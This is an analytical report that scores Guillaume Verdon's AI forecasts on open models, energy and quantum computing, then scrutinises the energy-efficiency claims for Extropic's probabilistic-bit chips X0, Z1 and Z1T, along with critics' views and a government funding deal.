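Governments have since stepped in. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Six companies also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 as part of a voluntary accord with the White House (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). But the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so the companies had reason to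 cooperate. Verdon predicted only that auditors would appear without compulsion, and they did, though Illinois evidently thought they would not be enough without it.

### Open and distributed AI

Verdon told Fridman that if open AI "trails not too far behind", no market leader can gain enough power to pull far ahead of everyone else. People sometimes credit him with predicting that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would keep up with the leaders, but his claim was conditional, and he was describing something he campaigned for.

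The condition has more or less been met. In December 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best publicly available ones by some months. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work, but they also want America to build up its own open models. In 2023 Verdon named Meta and the French company Mistral as the open competitors to watch.

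A few months' lag may also matter more than it used to. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lag equals what used to be a year's progress. The benefit Verdon expected from open models had not arrived by June 2026. They were widely available by then, yet he complained to Manifold that Anthropic had pulled too far ahead, so by his own account they had not prevented a dangerous lead. He expected Elon Musk's AI company to catch up once it had enough computing power, but gave no date.

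He also made a bolder forecast, that AI would become more distributed. He told Fridman in 2023 that AI was too centralised because companies collected data centrally and trained AI on it in a few places. He expected them to run out of internet text, and AI to move "closer to the perception", with many smaller systems out in the world gathering information and communicating with each other.

Part of this matches what has happened. Companies now often run AI as teams of agents that divide up a job, and the trade in practice environments suggests that text from the internet is no longer enough for training. But the agents mostly run in large data centres, and companies keep building more of these centres. Verdon's forecast was about where the computing happens, and that has not changed much so far. He gave no deadline, so the forecast has not failed.

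### Energy

*Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One*, published by Verdon's company Extropic in October 2025, says that the company had bet three years earlier that energy would become the limiting factor for AI scaling, and adds, "We were right." The date of the bet comes from the company's own recollection. When Verdon explained to Fridman in 2023 why he had founded Extropic, he talked about noise in quantum computers and the growth of generative AI, and did not mention an energy shortage.

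Power has become a bottleneck. Extropic wrote that almost every new data centre was struggling to find enough. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who was not selling thermodynamic chips, said on the BG2 podcast around the same time that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with power. But Extropic also said that scaling AI would require a major breakthrough in energy production or efficiency. A year later, there had been no such breakthrough, and Google DeepMind still credited more computing power for its above-trend model. Power shortages have made scaling slower and more expensive, but have not stopped it.

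Extropic also made a forecast about ordinary chips that others can check. Most of a processor's energy goes on moving information, because sending a bit along a wire means charging the wire up. The energy this takes is roughly

E = CV²

where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. The company wrote that neither had fallen significantly in the past decade and that it did not expect either to fall in the next one, which makes the forecast due in 2035. Even if it holds, ordinary chips could become more efficient in other ways. An eight-bit number takes half as many bits to move as a sixteen-bit one, for example, and AI models can often manage with the shorter kind.

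Verdon told Manifold that there are "only so many nuclear reactors we can build to power GPUs", the chips that run most AI. He expected progress to level off for a while until computers based on physics, such as his own, start the next cycle. This seems to conflict with the "one big exponential" he described in 2023. He could reconcile the two claims by saying that long-run growth consists of many spurts, but then neither a boom nor a plateau would count against him. He gave no date for the plateau, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace suggests that it had not begun by November 2026.

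He made a more definite prediction about how AI's power use compares with the brain's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and he guessed that one of Anthropic's strongest models needed something like a megawatt. That would be 50,000 times as much, though a cluster that size can serve many people at once. He said AI would close the gap "or get closer to closing that gap" over the next decade, but almost any improvement in efficiency would count as getting closer.

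### Quantum computers

Verdon told Fridman that he was "bullish on quantum computing on a 10, 15-year timescale", meaning between 2033 and 2038. He never said exactly what the machines would do by then, but he said they would be a poor choice for ordinary deep learning. He thought they could help with chemistry, nuclear physics and data from quantum sensors, so a fair test is whether anyone finds them worth paying for in one of those fields.

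He also said researchers were starting to cross the error-correction threshold, the point at which adding more parts to a quantum computer removes more errors than it introduces. Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) demonstrated this clearly a year later. The researchers stored one quantum bit, or qubit, in grids of three sizes, and each step up in size cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.1. They estimated that a qubit that fails only once in a million cycles would need 1,457 physical qubits, and their chip had 105. Useful chemistry would probably take hundreds of such reliable qubits or more, so his long timescale was sensible.

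| Prediction | Made | What would count as a hit | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fast takeoff | Dec 2023 | Going from human-level to vastly superhuman AI takes years | Not yet due |
| Progress is one exponential | Dec 2023 | A steady growth rate | Mixed |
| AI research is "computationally irreducible" | June 2026 | No clear test | Too vague |
| Markets select for reliable AI | Dec 2023 | Serious faults become rarer | Mixed |
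| Auditors appear without compulsion | Dec 2023 | Outside audits before any law requires them | Held |
| Open models close behind prevent a runaway leader | Dec 2023 | A small lag and no dominant company | Mixed |
| AI becomes distributed | Dec 2023 | Much AI computing leaves large data centres | Not yet due |
| Musk's company catches up | June 2026 | It matches the leading models | Not yet due |
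| Energy limits AI scaling | 2022, by Extropic's account | Power shortages hold back growth | Mixed: a bottleneck, but growth continues |
| Wire capacitance and voltage stay about the same | Oct 2025 | No large fall by 2035 | Not yet due |
| AI levels off before physics-based computing takes over | June 2026 | A plateau, then a switch of hardware | Not yet due |
| AI gets closer to the brain's efficiency | June 2026 | Almost any improvement by 2036 | Not yet due |
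| Quantum computing pays off in 10 to 15 years | Dec 2023 | Paid use in chemistry, nuclear physics or sensing by 2038 | Not yet due |

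## What has Extropic promised, and what has it delivered?

Verdon forecasts that AI will level off until physics-based computers take over, and his company, Extropic, is trying to build such a computer. Its chip, the thermodynamic sampling unit (TSU), is a network of pbits, which are circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1 with odds the user can set. By early December 2026, Extropic had shipped a small research machine and sent the design of a much larger chip to the factory, but had not reported any measurements from the larger chip.

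### How the chip works

Engineers normally run transistors at a high enough voltage that noise almost never turns a 0 into a 1. Extropic runs the transistors in a pbit at such a low voltage that the random movement of electrons pushes the output back and forth between 0 and 1. A control voltage sets the probability of a 1, which follows an S-shaped curve from 0% at one extreme of the voltage to 100% at the other.

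A pbit on its own is just a random number generator. It becomes more useful when the outputs of its neighbours feed into its control voltage. Call the two output levels +1 and −1. The chance that a pbit's next value is +1 is then

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(h + J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + ...)))

Here each x is a neighbour's current value, each J is the strength of the connection to that neighbour, and h is the pbit's bias. Two connected pbits tend to take the same value if J is positive and different values if it is negative.

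If two pbits have J = 1 and no bias, the first has an 88% chance of going to +1 when the second is at +1, and a 12% chance when the second is at −1. The chip updates the pbits in turn, each using the other's latest value, which is called Gibbs sampling. In the long run, both pbits are at +1 44% of the time, both are at −1 44% of the time, and each of the two mixed states occurs 6% of the time.

This is a very small energy-based model, which gives each possible output an "energy" and makes low-energy outputs more probable. The energy here is −J times the product of the two values, so it is −1 when the pbits agree and +1 when they differ. A state's probability is proportional to exp(−energy), so each agreeing state is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each mixed one. With thousands of pbits, some can represent the pixels of an image. Training adjusts the connections until the low-energy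 states look like pictures of shoes, for example, and the chip then produces new ones by sampling.

Connected pbits have to update at different times. If two with different values updated at once, they would probably just swap values. Extropic therefore divides its pbits into two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and updates one group at a time.

Strong connections cause a worse problem. With J = 3, the two pbits agree 99.75% of the time, but once both are at +1, it takes about 400 updates on average for one to flip. Anyone who stops sampling too early will see only half of the possible outcomes. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) describes how this has held back earlier machines of this type, because a model that fits real data well tends to get stuck. Verdon, his co-founder Trevor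 McCourt and their co-authors get around this by chaining several simpler models. The first starts from random dots, and each one removes some of the noise left by the one before.

Extropic hopes to save energy mainly by using shorter wires. A GPU keeps a model's parameters in memory and carries them to separate circuits that do the arithmetic, so it has to charge a lot of wire. A TSU stores each connection strength next to the pbits that use it, and pbits exchange signals only with others nearby. Jelinčič and colleagues expect each pbit and its supporting circuitry to be about 6 micrometres across. At the same voltage, charging a wire that runs the length of a 6-millimetre chip takes about 1,000 times as much energy as charging one between adjacent pbits. But the chip can only run models whose connections are few and mostly short.

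### From superconductors to transistors

Extropic raised $14.1 million in a seed round in December 2023, according to Sumability's *Startup Unveils Superconducting AI Chips Claiming Major Performance Leap*. In March 2024, Extropic published a short technical "litepaper". The accompanying announcement, *Ushering in the Thermodynamic Future*, promised AI accelerators "many orders of magnitude faster and more energy efficient" than digital processors.

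The prototype in the litepaper was made of aluminium and had to be cold enough to superconduct, The Decoder reported. Aluminium superconducts only within about 1.2 degrees of absolute zero, so such a chip needs an elaborate refrigerator, which would rule it out for robots and most other small devices. Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors* adds that the company was also developing semiconductor devices that would work at room temperature and reach a larger market. Everything Extropic has since announced for sale or early access comes from this semiconductor line.

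The first of these was X0, a test chip from early 2025. In October 2025 the company unveiled XTR-0, a desktop machine that connects X0 chips to conventional processors. Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) calls X0 "too small for this to be commercially useful". But the chip worked as designed, and it showed that pbits could be built from ordinary transistors. Earlier pbits had mostly relied on exotic components that are hard to manufacture in bulk. By summer 2026 the company had built dozens of XTR-0 machines and shipped them to early users.

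### Z1

WIRED reported in October 2025 that Extropic had promised a larger chip for 2026. Extropic's own explainer that month called the chip Z1 but gave no date. In *From One to One Billion*, published in summer 2026, Extropic announced that it had taped out Z1, meaning that it had sent the finished design to the factory. Customers are to get early access in 2027. Extropic kept its 2026 promise if it meant only a finished design, but if it meant chips that customers could use, the date has slipped to 2027.

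Z1 has 269,568 pbits, each connected to as many as 16 others. It is meant to update them 50 million times a second on less than one watt. Extropic plans to sell a small stick with two of the chips and a card with 16, and to build a cluster with a billion pbits.

Extropic has not announced a working Z1 chip, though it may already have some in its laboratory, since factories usually take a few months to make a chip from a finished design. Its September 2026 energy figures for Z1 were theoretical, and in late November its product page, *Thermodynamic Hardware*, still listed the stick and the card as "early access 2027".

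### The 10,000-fold claim

In October 2025 Extropic wrote that its new image-generating models, running on TSUs, "could be 10,000x more energy efficient" than modern algorithms on GPUs. The figure comes from work by Jelinčič and colleagues, who tested their models on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with every pixel reduced to black or white. They had no TSU, so they simulated one on GPUs. For comparison, they ran several conventional image generators on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020.

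They estimated the TSU's energy use by multiplying:

energy per image = steps × updates per step × pbits × energy per update

Each step updated 4,900 pbits 250 times and used 1.6 nanojoules in total, so eight steps would use about 13 nanojoules. One type of conventional generator, measured on the A100 at three levels of image quality, used 150 microjoules per image at the middle level, about 12,000 times as much as the eight steps.

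The researchers had measured only one part of the TSU in the laboratory, the circuit that produces random bits. They calculated the energy used by the wiring, the clock and the circuits that set the odds for each bit. They warned that their model "almost certainly underestimates" a complete device's energy consumption, but expected it to be right to within a factor of ten.

Extropic's later figures suggest that the earlier energy estimate was about ten times too low. That estimate of 1.6 nanojoules covers about 1.2 million updates, or 1.3 femtojoules each, while the company's 2026 estimate for Z1 is 13 femtojoules per sample. If a sample on Z1 means one update of one pbit, as it appears to, the energy advantage drops from about 10,000-fold to about 1,000-fold, which would still be a remarkable saving.

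It is less clear that the saving would carry over to harder problems. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues had to add a conventional neural network to translate between the photographs and the pbits. They estimated that this hybrid would use about a tenth of the energy of a purely conventional model. They also wrote that it would be "naive" to expect models designed around convenient wiring to handle arbitrarily complex data by themselves. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, a report on the later journal version, also describes scaling as unsolved.

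*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026), from another group, reports measurements of a working machine that reached a target solution 17 to 25 times faster than a GPU and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. A version with a twentieth as many pbits, tested on smaller problems, used under 2% of the GPU's energy. The task was to search for low-energy states, not to generate images, and a chip designed specifically for pbits could do better. But so far, the measured energy savings on large pbit machines are much smaller than those Extropic has simulated.

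### The 100-fold claim

Most of today's demand for AI computing comes from transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) introduces a transformer-like language model adapted to Z1 and claims "over 100x energy efficiency gains vs GPUs".

Extropic estimated Z1's energy use for the comparison from theory and from experiments with similar pbits on X0, without using a Z1 chip. It also calculated, rather than measured, the energy used by its baseline, Nvidia's H100 GPU. In this design, Z1 runs the layers with few connections, and an FPGA, a conventional chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, does most of the rest. The system would use 294.52 nanojoules per token (a word or piece of a word), of which Z1 would use 8.74 and the FPGA 285.78, or 97%.

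The saving depends on how busy the GPU is, because a GPU that spends much of its time waiting for data does less work for the same energy. The last column below shows what the saving would be if Z1 used no energy.

| Share of the H100's peak speed in use | H100 energy per token | Saving with Z1T | Saving if Z1 used no energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9 µJ | 139-fold | 143-fold |
| 40% | 10.2 µJ | 35-fold | 36-fold |
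| 50% | 8.17 µJ | 28-fold | 29-fold |
| 100% | 4.09 µJ | 14-fold | 14-fold |

The claim of a more than 100-fold advantage holds only if the H100 runs at less than about 14% of its peak. Extropic argues that GPUs often run that slowly on models with so few connections, but it also notes that they reach about 40% of peak on large language models such as Llama 3. People choosing hardware would want to compare Z1T with the best model a GPU can run, which would have denser connections.

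The last column also shows that even a Z1 that used no energy would raise the saving by only 3%, because the FPGA would still use 286 nanojoules. Extropic says that moving more of the work onto low-power circuits could bring the saving up to 1,000-fold. With the H100 at 10% of its peak, a 1,000-fold saving would limit the whole system to 40.9 nanojoules per token, so everything outside Z1 could use only 32 nanojoules instead of 286. With the H100 at 50%, the limit would be 8.17 nanojoules, which is less than Z1 alone is expected to use.

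These figures also leave out the last step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary to choose the next one. Extropic discloses that running this step on the FPGA raises the total to about 136 microjoules per token. On Extropic's assumptions about the H100, scoring about 50,000 tokens at about 1,000 operations each adds 91 microjoules at 10% of peak, which brings the GPU's total to 132 and eliminates the saving. Extropic suggests running this step on a GPU or another accelerator, but its system would then use about 91 microjoules against the GPU's 132, a 1.4-fold saving.

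This is partly a result of testing such a small model. Apart from the final step, even the densely connected version that Extropic ran on the H100 for comparison has only 11.55 million parameters, and Z1T, with far fewer connections, has far fewer. In a model with a billion parameters or more, that step would be a small part of the total, and Extropic could regain most of the saving. But it would first have to show that larger models of this kind work well. Its best runs reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of about 4.3, compared with 3.4 for the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That is roughly the difference between choosing among 74 equally likely tokens and choosing among 30. Extropic projects that catching up would take nearly 50 times as much training computation as its largest runs used.

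Extropic itself published the table of GPU speeds, the FPGA's share and the energy used by the final step, so readers can do these calculations. Its estimate also leaves out the energy for moving data between Z1 and the FPGA, and the company did not work out how many Z1 chips the model would need.

### Critics and a paid replication

Some engineers who discussed the October 2025 launch online thought little about it was new. They argued that people have understood computers made of random circuits for decades, and that the new part was a compact source of random bits. One doubted that such a source could be reliable without bulky circuitry to correct it. Another, who had been sceptical from the start, was pleasantly surprised to see real hardware and thought it might become useful after much more research.

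Extropic has decent evidence that its random-bit circuit is reliable. Jelinčič and colleagues simulated about 200 copies of the circuit under each of three sets of manufacturing conditions and found that it tolerated the variation. The company has since said that it successfully tested versions of X0 from two factories. Neither result shows that a quarter of a million pbits will work together on one chip, which Extropic has to demonstrate with Z1.

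Normal Computing, a rival chip company, argues in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* that probabilistic bits require users to train new models, whereas customers want to run the models they already have. Extropic has released programming tools to make the switch easier and is working on a compiler that translates programs for its chips. But Z1T supports Normal's point, since Extropic had to redesign the transformer and train it from scratch.

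Extropic can answer doubts about its simulations by pointing to a replication by an independent researcher, whom it paid to reproduce its October 2025 results. It also released the code, so anyone with a GPU can repeat the work, which makes the payment less of a concern than usual. But rerunning a simulation can only check the quality of the generated images, not how much energy a finished chip will use.

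### A thousandfold every year

Extropic wrote in summer 2026 that it had set out three years earlier to scale its systems "1000x year over year", which is a factor of a billion over three years. If it started with a single pbit in 2023, as the title *From One to One Billion* suggests, it should have had a billion by the time it published the announcement. It had a design for a chip with 269,568 pbits, and the machines it had shipped contained only a few.

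The jump from X0 to Z1 is still impressive. If X0 has about ten pbits, Z1 has about 27,000 times as many, and about a year and a half passed between the two. Extropic's target of a thousandfold increase a year would give about 32,000 times as many over that period. Extropic is therefore close to its target on paper when measured by pbit count, but it will have delivered the gain only once Z1 works.

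Most of the next jump will come from using more chips. A billion pbits takes about 3,700 Z1 chips, or 232 of the planned cards. Another thousandfold increase the year after would take 3.7 million chips, and one more after that would take 3.7 billion. Unless each chip holds vastly more pbits, the goal will soon require an absurd number of chips. The number of pbits is also a poor measure of how much useful work a system does, just as a GPU's transistor count is a poor measure of how well it runs a language model.

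### Money from the government

On 29 July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, more than five times its seed round. The money would help bring the first Z1 clusters into operation, pay for tests on generative AI, and fund Z1.5, a new version of the chip made at an American factory. The letter is non-binding, and any payment depends on final agreements and on Extropic reaching project milestones.

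The deal is in tension with Verdon's politics, because he wants to keep AI and the state apart and fears an alliance between AI companies and the government. In October 2025, Extropic also wrote that expanding energy production needs "the support of a nation-state", while a dozen people in a garage could build a more efficient computer. Nine months later, it was asking a government to help fund that computer.

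Verdon can reply that paying for chip research does not give officials control over what AI models say or who may use them. Extropic also points out that federal programmes were the first large customers for integrated circuits, and the industry that grew out of them did not become a state monopoly. If the chips became cheap and widely available, they could spread computing power as he wants.

The Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Extropic is waiting for the department to approve its milestones, so it has a strong reason not to criticise it. In the announcement, Verdon said Extropic was "proud to partner with the Trump Administration".
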